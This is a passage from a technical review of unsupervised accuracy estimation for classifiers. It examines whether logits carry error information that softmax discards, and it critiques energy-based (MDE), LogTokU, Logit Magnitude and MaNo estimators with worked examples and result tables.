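With a hundred classes, taking the maximum discards 980,000 numbers, 98 times as many as softmax. With two classes, the counts for softmax and averaging differ by at most one. These counts are only a rough guide, because a discarded number matters only if it carries information about whether predictions are correct. The common level of a classifier's logits, which softmax removes, might be pure noise or might be the only number that reveals a shift.

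### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a general rule about such chains. The data-processing inequality states that processing an observation cannot increase the information it contains about something else. Here, information means mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces one's uncertainty about another, on average. For a single input, the rule gives

information about correctness in the logits ≥ in the probabilities ≥ in the confidence

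The same holds for a whole target set and its accuracy, with average confidence as the last and least informative link.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that a one-to-one step preserves information, while a step that merges different inputs into the same output can reduce it. Taking the logarithm of the probabilities is one-to-one. Softmax merges sets of logits that differ only by a constant added to every logit. Taking the maximum merges all outputs with the same top probability, and averaging merges all data sets with the same mean.

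The inequality gives some support for using logits, because if we knew exactly how logits relate to correctness on the target data, no estimate based on probabilities could beat the best one based on logits. But logits and probabilities are equally informative if the common level adds no information about correctness beyond what the probabilities already contain.

The rule also describes the best possible use of the data, which nobody achieves with a limited validation set. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied two classes whose examples scatter evenly around two centres. Their classifier estimates the centres from training examples and assigns each new example to the nearer one. They proved that, for any finite number of training examples, some processing improves this classifier, although none can improve the ideal classifier, which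 knows the true centres.

Suppose there are ten training examples per class, each with 1,000 numbers, and the classes are far enough apart that the ideal classifier would be wrong 2.3% of the time. By their formula, the classifier with estimated centres is wrong about 30% of the time. Reducing each example to 100 numbers, while preserving the distance between the centres, cuts this to about 10%. The discarded numbers contained only noise, which had made the estimated centres inaccurate.

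A similar trade-off applies to accuracy estimators. An estimator fitted on a few hundred labelled examples may do better with a single confidence per input than with a thousand logits, even though the logits contain more information. This is a reason to expect crude methods such as ATC, which fits a single threshold, to perform well when there are many classes and few validation examples. The analogy is loose, however, because Turgeman and Tirer's reduction keeps everything that separates the classes, while taking the maximum is not guaranteed to.

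### Information that is present but hard to use

Information can also survive a processing step in a form that a simple method cannot use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone else. They define usable information as the reduction in uncertainty achieved by the best predictor from a permitted family, such as all linear models. Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does, but it can never increase mutual information.

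The idea is still under development. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) criticizes standard information theory for assuming that observers have unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

When confidences are close to 1, softmax can make differences between logit gaps hard for a linear fit to use. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time when the gap between its logits is 10, and 99% of the time when it is 20. A straight line fitted to the gap could easily capture this difference, but one fitted to the confidence would have to rise by nine percentage points between 0.99995 and 0.999999998, and would then fit poorly everywhere else. The gap can still be recovered from the two probabilities by taking the logarithm of their ratio.

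How much saturation matters depends on the estimator:

- Average confidence treats both groups as certain to be right.
- Reweighting with ten intervals of equal width puts every gap above 2.2 into the top interval, from 0.9 to 1, so it cannot distinguish a gap of 3 from one of 40. Intervals with equal numbers of inputs could.
- With two classes, ATC gives the same estimate from the gap as from the confidence, because both put the inputs in the same order, apart from ties caused by rounding.

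An estimator that works better on logits than on probabilities may therefore be benefiting from the common level, which softmax removes, or from a more convenient form of the gaps, which softmax keeps. One could test this by running the same estimator on the logits, on the logits minus their common level, and on the probabilities. A difference between the first two runs would come from the common level, while a difference between the last two would come from the form of the numbers, because the logits minus their common level and the probabilities can be computed from each other. Someone who had stored only the probabilities could get the same benefit from the change of form by taking logarithms.

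## Whether the common level of the logits predicts errors

Softmax discards only the common level, the average of an input's logits. An accuracy estimator can therefore do better with logits than with softmax probabilities only if the common level helps predict errors once the gaps between the logits are known. Liu and colleagues believe it does. They offer an argument about how training shapes the logits and a plot of one classifier's errors, but neither is conclusive. Other researchers have built scores that depend on the common level, for image classifiers and more recently for language models.

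### Why the logits might lie in a narrow band

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce a loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Its gradient shows how fast the loss rises as each logit rises. For the logit of class *k*, the gradient is

∂*L*/∂*z*ₖ = *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 does show a cat. The gradient is then −0.335 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse. These numbers add up to zero, as they always do, because the probabilities and the labels both sum to 1. A step against the gradient raises the cat logit by as much as it lowers the other two together, so the common level stays the same.

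The gradient is perpendicular to the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), the direction in which all logits rise equally. Liu and colleagues conclude that training spreads the logits in every other direction but leaves their position along this one unchanged. The logits should then lie close to a flat surface, which is a line for two classes and a plane for three.

They estimate the band's width from the random weights that a network starts with. Suppose the last layer receives *m* features (the numbers in the representation) and scores *c* classes. An input's position along the all-ones direction is the sum of its logits divided by √*c*. If the features are independent and average zero, the variance of this position is *m* times the weight variance times the feature variance. Xavier initialisation, a standard recipe, sets the weight variance to 2/(*m* + *c*), and Liu and colleagues take the feature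 variance to be below 2/*m*. The variance of the position is then below 4/(*m* + *c*), which gives

band width < 2*q* √(4/(*m* + *c*))

where *q* is the number of standard deviations needed on each side to cover a chosen share of inputs. With 128 features, 10 classes and 99.9% coverage, *q* is 3.291 and the width is below 1.121. The common level would then vary by at most 0.35, which is 1.121 divided by √10.

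### What happens to the band during training

This calculation describes a network before training. It gives the same variance in every direction, so the initial logits form a round cloud rather than a band. A band appears only if training stretches the cloud in the other directions but not in the direction of the common level.

The figure of 1.121 also depends on the size of the features. With 128 features, the limit of 2/*m* keeps their variance below 0.016. With a variance of 1, the same formula would give a width of about 9. Real features also don't average zero in ResNet18, which Liu and colleagues use for most of their image tests, because its last layer receives averages of numbers that are never negative. A non-zero average only moves the band, but features that rise and fall together can widen it.

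The gradient argument is correct for the last layer under plain gradient descent. Each class's weights change by its logit gradient times the features, and the logit gradients sum to zero over the classes, so the weight changes do too. In the cat, dog and horse example, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2) sum to (2, −1), and training never changes this sum.

Even when the sum of the weights is fixed, the common level can still vary between inputs because their features differ. In the example, the common level is (2 × first feature − second feature)/3, which is 1 for the photograph with features of 2 and 1, and 1.67 for one with features of 3 and 1.

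Training the encoder also changes the features. For the cat photograph, the gradient with respect to the two features is −0.245 and 0.065. One full gradient step moves the features to 2.245 and 0.935, and the common level rises from 1 to 1.18. The common level changes even though the gradient with respect to the logits has no component along the all-ones direction, because the encoder can only move the logits by changing features that they all share.

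Weight decay also reduces the sum of the classes' weights in the last layer, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For their CIFAR networks, Liu and colleagues list a starting learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Under plain gradient descent, each step at these settings multiplies the sum by 0.99995, so 20,000 steps would leave 37% of it. Gradients in the last layer keep rebuilding the differences between the classes' weights but not their sum. With enough decay, the common level becomes nearly the same for every input, so softmax discards almost no useful information.

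Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so the steps no longer cancel. Its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. In the example, it raises both cat weights and lowers the dog and horse weights, so the sum falls.

With two classes, however, the gradients for the two sets of weights are always exact opposites, so Adam takes equal and opposite steps and preserves the sum. Liu and colleagues trained their two-class Waterbirds classifier with Adam and mention no weight decay for it, so the sum of its two sets of weights probably stayed at its random starting value. This is not true of the networks they trained with Adam on Office-31, which has 31 classes, or on handwritten digits, which have ten.

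The common level can thus vary between inputs and could carry information about errors, though the last layer gives little reason to expect this. If the encoder is frozen and plain gradient descent trains only the last layer, the common level remains a sum of the features with the same random weights throughout training. This sum may happen to be related to errors, but training does not make it so. If the encoder is trained too, a relationship could develop, but whether it does has to be tested on data.

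### The errors on Waterbirds

As evidence, Liu and colleagues plot the Waterbirds validation set. Each image is a point, with its logit for class 0 on the horizontal axis and its logit for class 1 on the vertical axis, and the colour shows whether the prediction was right. The points form a band roughly at right angles to the diagonal on which the two logits are equal. In a similar plot for CIFAR-10, with its classes merged into three, the logits lie near a plane.

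Liu and colleagues make two observations about the errors. The first is that errors on class 0 occur further from the diagonal than errors on class 1, so a confident prediction of class 0 is less trustworthy. This is a good reason to treat the classes differently, but doing so does not require logits, because softmax keeps both the distance from the diagonal and the predicted class.

They also observe that errors on class 0 gather at the lower end of the band and errors on class 1 at the upper end. They take this as a sign that there is information along the all-ones direction, which softmax removes.

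However, the same pattern would appear if the band were slightly tilted and the common level added no information beyond the gap. This would be the case if, for example, the common level were always a tenth of the gap.

| Predicted class | Logit 0 minus logit 1 | Common level | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 30 |
| 1 | −4 | −0.4 | 2 |

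Most errors on class 0 have a common level that is low for that class, and most errors on class 1 have one that is high for that class, as on Waterbirds. But the gap determines the common level, so adding the common level cannot improve the prediction. In practice, the common level probably varies somewhat with the gap, because both are weighted sums of the same features.

A better test would compare error rates between images with the same predicted class and the same gap but different common levels. If the rates differed, the common level would help predict errors. Liu and colleagues don't report these rates. Their plot also shows only source data, so any relationship found there might not hold under distribution shift.

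### The energy score

Energy scores offer more evidence, because they depend on the common level and researchers have tested them under shift. The energy of an input is

*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

or, with a temperature *T*, −*T* log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*). The idea comes from energy-based models, which assign low energy to data that fit the model well. The sum is the same one that softmax divides by. Since the logarithm of the confidence is the largest logit minus the logarithm of this sum, rearranging gives

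log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) = largest logit − log(confidence)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the energy is −(2 + 0.41) = −2.41. The second term, here 0.41, is nearly zero when the classifier is very confident, so the energy is then approximately minus the largest logit.

Energy depends on the softmax probabilities as well as the common level of the logits. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits equals the common level plus the same quantity computed from the centred logits (the logits minus their common level), and the probabilities determine the centred logits.

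| Logits | Common level | Part recoverable from softmax | Energy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 2.5 | 1.55 | −4.05 | 0.953 |
| (10, 7) | 8.5 | 1.55 | −10.05 | 0.953 |
| (8, 2) | 5 | 3.00 | −8.00 | 0.998 |

The logits (10, 7) have lower energy than (8, 2), although they give a less confident prediction. If energy predicts errors better than confidence does, this might be because energy depends on the common level of the logits, but it might also be because energy expresses the gaps between them in a more convenient form.

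### An estimator built on energy

Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, use energy to estimate accuracy on a whole data set. They noticed that as fog in CIFAR-10 images got thicker, accuracy fell and average energy rose. Their estimator, Meta-Distribution Energy (MDE), goes a step further than the average. It works as follows:

1. Compute the energy of each of the *N* target inputs.
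2. Apply softmax to these energies, across the inputs instead of across the classes, so that each input gets a share and the shares sum to 1.
3. Average the negative logarithms of the shares.

The result simplifies to

MDE = log Σᵢ exp(*E*ᵢ) − (1/*N*) Σᵢ *E*ᵢ

To turn this score into an accuracy, Peng and colleagues fit a straight line on corrupted images with known labels, as MaNo's developers do.

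Because of the softmax in the middle step, adding the same constant to every input's energy leaves MDE unchanged, just as adding a constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. MDE therefore measures how much the energies vary and ignores their average.

| Energies | Average energy | MDE |
|---|---|---|
| −8, −8, −8, −8 | −8 | 1.39 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 1.39 |
| −8, −8, −2, −2 | −5 | 3.70 |

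The common level of the logits affects MDE only if that level varies from one input to the next. If a shift raised the energy of every input from −8 to −2, average energy would rise by 6, but MDE would not change.

MDE also depends on the number of inputs. With the same mix of energies, doubling the target set raises MDE by log 2, or about 0.69. MDE values are therefore comparable only between sets of equal size or after subtracting log *N* from each.

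Peng and colleagues support MDE with a theorem linking it to the cross-entropy loss. As the temperature approaches zero, an input's MDE term minus its loss is zero if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. But computing the loss requires the label, which the user doesn't have. The theorem also applies near zero temperature, whereas MDE worked best at a temperature of 1 in their experiments. The case for MDE therefore depends on its measured performance.

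### Results for the energy-based estimator

Peng and colleagues report very good results. The table gives their mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points on naturally shifted data, averaged over several networks and test sets. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and MNLI is a language task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | MNLI |
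|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8.61 | 10.90 | 16.08 |
| ATC | 8.15 | 11.37 | 15.77 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.42 | 3.84 | 8.44 |
| Average energy | 2.88 | 3.23 | 7.23 |
| MDE | 1.78 | 2.15 | 5.76 |

MDE beats average confidence by a wide margin, but most of the improvement is possible without the common level. The nuclear norm uses only softmax probabilities and achieves about three quarters of the improvement or more on each task. The remaining 1.6 to 2.7 points might come from the common level or, equally, from the way MDE combines the inputs' energies, since MDE also beats average energy, which uses the same energies.

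On corrupted images, a linear fit between MDE and accuracy had an average R-squared of 0.973 for CIFAR-10, 0.966 for CIFAR-100 and 0.977 for TinyImageNet. The corresponding values for average confidence were 0.954, 0.931 and 0.766. Both measures did worse on MNLI, at 0.680 for MDE and 0.499 for average confidence.

Xie and colleagues compared MDE with MaNo on more kinds of shift. The figures below are R-squared values for the best-fitting line, averaged over three networks.

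| Data set | Kind of shift | MDE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Corruption | 0.955 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruption | 0.986 | 0.936 |
| TinyImageNet | Corruption | 0.950 | 0.727 |
| ImageNet | Corruption | 0.897 | 0.981 |
| Entity-30 | Subpopulation | 0.925 | 0.781 |
| Living-17 | Subpopulation | 0.918 | 0.907 |
| PACS | Domain | 0.045 | 0.437 |
| Office-Home | Domain | 0.339 | 0.768 |
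| DomainNet | Domain | 0.419 | 0.671 |

MDE estimates accuracy well on corrupted images and under subpopulation shift, but it fails when the style of the images changes. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, MDE has almost no linear relationship with accuracy. It also does worse than the average confidence method on all three data sets with a change of domain. Peng and colleagues did not test on PACS, so their paper does not report this failure.

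With one of the three networks, ResNet50, average confidence also failed on PACS, with an R-squared of 0.070 against MDE's 0.059. This failure was avoidable, because COT reached an average R-squared of 0.857 on PACS using only softmax probabilities.

Success on corrupted images is also weak evidence that the common level predicts errors. As blur or noise increases, accuracy, confidence and energy tend to change together, so nearly any sensible score follows accuracy. A move from photographs to sketches might change the energies in a way that has little to do with accuracy, or change them all by a similar amount, which MDE cannot detect. Differences in the size of the PACS domains could add to the scatter if the comparison did not correct for them. The results show that a score can depend on the common level and still perform much worse than one that doesn't, but given these other possible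 explanations, they don't prove that the common level is useless on PACS.

### Logits as evidence in language models

The same idea has become popular in research on language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may give its top answer a low probability either because it has learned many correct answers or because it has learned none. When asked to name a US president, one model gave its top first name, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377 because it divided the probability among many correct answers. They think the size of the logits can separate the two cases, because training on more examples raises the logits of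 correct tokens.

This gives the common level a clearer purpose than it has in image classification, where each photograph normally has one correct class. Their method, LogTokU, takes the *K* largest logits and treats them as the parameters *α*ₖ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. Larger parameters make the distribution narrower, as if more evidence supported it. LogTokU then computes two kinds of uncertainty for each token:

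AU = −Σₖ (*α*ₖ/*α*₀) (*ψ*(*α*ₖ + 1) − *ψ*(*α*₀ + 1))

EU = *K* / Σₖ (*α*ₖ + 1)

Here *α*₀ is the sum of the *K* parameters and *ψ* is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when several tokens have similar logits. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when all the logits are low and the model presumably lacks knowledge. A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU), and a response's reliability is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

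EU is 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the average of the top *K* logits. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 4 and 1 as for logits of 10 and 7, but EU is 0.29 for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, however, *m* also depends on how far the top *K* logits exceed the rest, which is information that softmax keeps. Like energy, EU therefore mixes the common level with information from the gaps between logits.

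### Does training give the level a meaning?

Adding 10 to every logit of a language model would sharply lower EU without changing the text the model generates. The size of the logits can therefore measure the model's knowledge only if training makes the two correlate.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) give the same probabilities, but argue that cross-entropy still limits the size of the logits. They rewrite the loss as the sum of a term from evidential learning, which trains networks to output evidence, and a term they describe as a constraint on the logits.

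The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. If the token with the larger logit is correct, the evidential term rises from 0.644 for logits of (20, 18) to 0.660 for (30, 28). The other term falls by the same amount, so the total loss is 0.127 in both cases. Splitting the loss into two terms does not change its gradient, and the argument by Liu and colleagues that this gradient has no component along the all-ones direction applies to language models too. Training may still affect the common level through the encoder, weight decay or the optimiser, but then its meaning could differ between models.

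### Results in language models

The tests measure how well a score ranks individual answers, usually by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 70% to 80% for LogTokU across six Llama models. LogTokU beat entropy, the best alternative, by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

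Another experiment tests EU alone. Models labelled the emotion in a tweet and then chose whether to add a second label, which gained a point if it was right and could lose one if it was wrong. Using EU to make this choice gave the best score for all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points. This is better evidence that the average of the top logits is useful, but it does not separate the effect of the logits' common level from that of the gaps between them.

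Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, retested LogTokU on LLaMA2-70B and Qwen3-32B, using biomedical questions (BioASQ) and general knowledge questions (TriviaQA) as well as TruthfulQA. Two of these researchers had also worked on the original method.

| Model and questions | AUROC, entropy (%) | AUROC, LogTokU (%) |
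|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, TruthfulQA | 67.3 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B, BioASQ | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B, TriviaQA | 59.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, BioASQ | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | 66.6 | 75.2 |

The standard deviations are mostly 3 to 5 points, so only the last improvement is large compared with the noise. Logits gave no advantage on the biomedical questions.

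Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, interpret large logits in the opposite way. Their score, Logit Magnitude, adds up the positive logits among the top *K* at each token:

*u* = Σₖ max(*z*ₖ, 0)

They describe it as an L2 norm, which would be the square root of the summed squares, but their printed formula reduces to this plain sum. A response's score is the average over the tokens with the highest values, and a higher score means a less reliable answer. They reason that tokens with strong evidence have a large influence on the response, so the reliability of those tokens matters most. In LogTokU, by contrast, larger logits lower EU and count as a sign of knowledge.

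Both scores can work on the same data. On questions about news articles, Llama3-3B's AUROC was 72.8% with LogTokU and 72.7% with Logit Magnitude. This is possible because the scores select different tokens and LogTokU also uses AU. Still, the similar results make it hard to claim that a high logit level always means the same thing, such as more knowledge.

Logit Magnitude did well with newer models. For Qwen3.5-4B, its AUROC was 79.1% on conversational questions, 75.0% on news and 77.0% on medical records, even though it used only the first part of many responses. But it did worse than self-certainty, a score computed from token probabilities, with Llama3 on medical records. The logits were about equally large in Llama3-3B's best and worst answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made the model's outputs too sharp, whether its answers were right or wrong.

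None of these experiments measures how a logit score changes when the data shift. The test questions may differ from the models' training data, but the researchers don't compare scores on source and target data. Zhu and colleagues leave the effect of domain shift on logit scores to future work. They test a small companion model, MetaUE, on data sets other than its training set, but MetaUE predicts uncertainty from the question alone, without using the answer's logits.

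The experiments also provide little evidence about estimating accuracy over a whole data set. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it would stay the same if a shift raised every score by the same amount, even though any estimate based on the average score would then be wrong. Cui and colleagues come closest to testing such estimates because they also report calibration. They run answers from a large model through a small one and apply the LogTokU formulas to the small model's logits. On TruthfulQA, the ECE was between 0.066 and 0.074 for three large models. Since ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaging the same confidences would have estimated accuracy to within 7.4 percentage points.

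The logits in that experiment came from the small model rather than the model under test. On GPT-4's answers, the small model reached an AUROC of 77.8% before it was trained to imitate GPT-4 and 80.8% afterwards. Most of its ability to detect GPT-4's errors therefore came from how it processed the answers itself, which cannot reflect how much evidence GPT-4 had accumulated in training.

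## Logits as distances to decision boundaries

Xie and colleagues' estimator, MaNo, also starts from the logits. It does so to limit how much the exponential in softmax magnifies errors that a data shift causes in the logits, rather than to avoid losing information through softmax. On some data sets, MaNo therefore replaces the exponential with a function that grows more slowly.

MaNo (short for "matrix norm") turns each target input's logits into non-negative numbers that add up to one, collects them in a matrix with one row per input, and reduces the matrix to a single score. There is a geometric reason to expect this score to follow accuracy.

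### Distances to hyperplanes

All representations that give class *k* a logit of exactly zero lie on a flat surface, or hyperplane, which is a line when the representation has only two numbers. The distance from an input's representation to that hyperplane is

distance = |*z*ₖ| / ‖*w*ₖ‖

where ‖*w*ₖ‖ is the length of the class's weight vector (its list of weights in the last layer), which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Xie and colleagues conclude that the size of a logit, ignoring its sign, is proportional to the distance from that class's decision boundary.

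In the cat, dog and horse example, the photograph with a representation of (2, 1) is at a distance of 2 from the cat hyperplane and 1 from the dog hyperplane, and it lies on the horse hyperplane. However, the same logit can correspond to different distances for different classes. A photograph with a representation of (3, 1) has a logit of 1 for both dog and horse, but its distance is 1 from the dog hyperplane and only 0.45 from the horse hyperplane, because the horse weight vector, (1, −2), is longer.

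A bigger difficulty is that the classifier switches from cat to dog where the two logits are equal, not at these hyperplanes, where one logit is zero. The distance to that boundary is the gap between the two logits, which softmax preserves, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. For the first photograph, this distance is 1/1.41 = 0.71.

Adding the vector (1, 1) to the weights of all three classes changes all of a photograph's logits by the same amount, so every prediction and probability stays the same. The distances to the boundaries between classes also stay the same, but the first photograph's distances to the three zero hyperplanes change from 2, 1 and 0 to 2.24, 1.79 and 1.34. The softmax probabilities and the last layer's weights are therefore enough to compute the distances that decide whether a prediction flips, but computing the distances to the zero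 hyperplanes also requires the logits' common level.

### Low-density separation

Distance predicts accuracy only if mistakes happen mainly near the boundaries. Xie and colleagues derive this from the low-density separation assumption, which Chapelle and Zien proposed in 2005 for training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. Under this assumption, the best decision boundaries run through regions with few inputs. Most inputs lie far from a boundary that separates two clusters, and on the correct side of it, whereas a boundary that cuts through the middle of a cluster leaves similar inputs on both sides, so their distances are of little use for telling which predictions are right. As support, Xie and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mickisch and colleagues, in which misclassified examples lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

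Chapelle and Zien assumed that the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution, which is not the case here. To allow for a shift, Xie and colleagues write the logits as *z* = *z*\* + *ε*, where softmax of *z*\* gives the true class probabilities *p*, and *ε* is an error they call prediction bias. They then prove a limit on how far the classifier's probabilities *s* can be from the true ones:

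KL(*p* ‖ *s*) ≤ Σₖ *p*ₖ (maxⱼ *ε*ⱼ − *ε*ₖ)

The KL divergence on the left measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the true logits for a photograph are 2, 1 and 0, with 2 for cat and 1 for dog. If the classifier overstates the dog logit by 2, the upper limit on the divergence is 1.51 and the actual divergence is 0.45. If it overstates the cat logit by 2 instead, the limit is 0.67 and the actual divergence is 0.33. An error in favour of a class that is already likely does less harm. If the classifier overstates all three logits by 2, the limit is zero, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

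### Replacing the exponential

The exponential turns an added error into a multiplied one, since exp(*z*\* + *ε*) = exp(*z*\*) × exp(*ε*). Overstating a logit by 2 multiplies its exponential by 7.39. Xie and colleagues explain the problem through the Taylor series, which writes the exponential as an endless sum:

exp(*z*) = 1 + *z* + *z*²/2 + *z*³/6 + …

The error appears in every term after the first, and they argue that it accumulates. Their remedy, which Xie and colleagues describe in a 2025 talk as truncating the errors, is to keep only the first three terms:

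*v*(*z*) = 1 + *z* + *z*²/2

MaNo then divides each class's value by the total, as softmax does. The polynomial reduces the effect of large errors. Overstating a logit of 3 by 2 raises its value from 8.5 to 18.5, a factor of 2.2, whereas with softmax's exponential the factor would be 7.39. In practice, Xie and colleagues also subtract each input's lowest value from all its values before dividing, so that none is negative.

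But the first three terms are close to the exponential only for logits near zero. With logits of 3, 0 and −5, the results are very different.

| Logit | Exponential | Softmax | Polynomial | Lowest subtracted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.09 | 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.00 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0.50 |

Softmax gives almost all the probability to the first class, while the polynomial gives the first and last classes equal weight. (Without the subtraction, the shares would be 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47.) The weights are equal because the polynomial is a parabola with its lowest point at −1, and the logits 3 and −5 are both 4 away from that point. If the last logit were −9, its class would get 81% of the weight, even though its logit is the lowest.

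This doesn't affect predictions, because MaNo never uses the polynomial to pick a class. But the polynomial measures how far each logit lies from −1 in either direction, so it is not a milder version of softmax. This fits quite well with the idea that the absolute size of a logit reflects a distance, but Xie and colleagues justify the polynomial by the accumulation of errors and don't discuss the weight it gives to very negative logits.

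With two classes, subtracting the lowest value gives one class a share of 1 and the other a share of 0 unless the two values are equal, so MaNo's score would be the same for every data set. None of MaNo's benchmarks has only two classes, but the polynomial would be useless for two-class tasks such as Waterbirds or separating radar targets from clutter.

### The polynomial depends on the common level

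Adding a constant to every logit has no effect on softmax, but it changes the output of the polynomial.

| Logits | Softmax | Polynomial shares |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −5) | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 |
| (8, 5, 0) | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.00 |
| (3.67, 0.67, −4.33), centred | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.70, 0.00, 0.30 |

The polynomial therefore uses the common level of the logits, which softmax discards, although Xie and colleagues don't give this as a reason for choosing it. This could help if the common level predicts the model's errors. But errors in the common level can then also affect the score, whereas they don't affect softmax.

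Centring the logits first would remove this dependence. The MaNo code of Xie and colleagues, which Devilder and Degos reproduced in a 2025 blog post, passes the network's outputs to the normalisation function without centring them, and the paper's formula for that function doesn't include centring either. Unless the function departs from the paper, MaNo's scores depend on the common level whenever it uses the polynomial.

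The same code also puts the network in training mode. ResNets, the image networks in most of the experiments, contain layers that rescale their inputs. In this mode, those layers use the average and spread of the current batch of images instead of values stored from the source data. The logits that MaNo scores can therefore differ from those of the same classifier in normal use, and they depend on which images share a batch. In a smaller departure from the paper, the code averages the scores of separate batches instead of computing a single score for the whole target set.

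### The L4 norm and Tsallis entropy

After normalisation, each of the *n* inputs has a row of *k* numbers *s*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. MaNo's score is the fourth root of the average fourth power of all the entries:

score = ( (1/*nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ⁴ )^(1/4)

The score is a scaled L4 norm. Raising the matrix entries to the fourth power gives confident rows far more weight than uncertain ones. A power of 1 would be useless, because every row adds up to one and the score would never change. As the power grows without limit, the score approaches the largest entry in the matrix. Xie and colleagues use a power of 4 throughout and found that powers from 2 to 5 gave satisfactory results on five data sets.

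For one photograph with logits of 3, 0 and −5, the score is 0.72 with softmax and 0.45 with the polynomial. The highest possible score depends on the number of classes. If every prediction were certain, the score would be 0.61 with seven classes and 0.35 with 65 classes. A straight line that relates the score to accuracy for one classifier therefore won't fit another with a different number of classes.

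The L4 norm takes much less computation than the nuclear norm, but it treats each entry separately, so it ignores how the predictions are spread over the classes. If a model predicts with certainty that four images are all cats, the L4 norm is 0.84. It is also 0.84 if the model predicts with certainty that two are cats and two are dogs, whereas the nuclear norm differs between the two cases.

Xie and colleagues connect their score to Tsallis entropy, a family of uncertainty measures that includes ordinary entropy as a limiting case. The version that matches the fourth power is

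*H*(*s*) = (1 − Σⱼ *s*ⱼ⁴) / 12

It is zero when one class has all the weight and largest when all classes have equal weight. Substituting it into the definition of the score gives

score⁴ = 1/*k* − (12/*k*) × (average *H* over the target set)

The score therefore falls exactly when average uncertainty rises. This identity holds for any matrix whose rows are probabilities, so it doesn't show that uncertainty follows accuracy. MaNo's argument for that link requires low-density separation and a small enough prediction bias.

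The identity also shows that MaNo, with softmax as the normalisation, is close to older estimators such as average confidence. Both average one number per input and differ only in the formula for that number. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, in *On orderings of probability vectors and unsupervised performance estimation*, studied such formulas as scores for ATC and found that nearly all the common ones give the same estimate when there are two classes. ATC counts inputs whose score is above a threshold, but MaNo averages the fourth powers of the softmax probabilities, so its estimate depends on the formula even with two classes.

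### When MaNo uses the polynomial

MaNo sometimes uses softmax instead of the polynomial. Xie and colleagues found that softmax worked better on Office-Home, a collection of photographs, clip art and other pictures of everyday objects, while the polynomial worked better on PACS. They attribute this to calibration, because a ResNet18 network was well calibrated on Office-Home and poorly calibrated on PACS. When they varied the number of Taylor terms, more terms improved the results on Office-Home, fewer improved them on PACS, and three gave the best average.

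Users can't measure calibration without labels, so MaNo uses a substitute. It computes the average negative logarithm of the softmax probabilities over all classes and inputs:

criterion = −(1/*nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log *p*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ)

The criterion is low when probabilities are evenly spread and high when they are concentrated on a few classes. MaNo uses the polynomial for the whole data set if the criterion is at most 5, and softmax otherwise. If every input in a data set had logits of 3, 0 and −5, the criterion would be 3.72, so MaNo would use the polynomial.

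The criterion measures confidence, not calibration. Xie and colleagues assume that a confident classifier has low prediction bias, so softmax is safe to use, and that an unconfident one has high bias. They exclude classifiers that are confident but often wrong, which no normalisation can correct. MaNo therefore uses the polynomial to counter overconfidence, but only when the classifier is not very confident.

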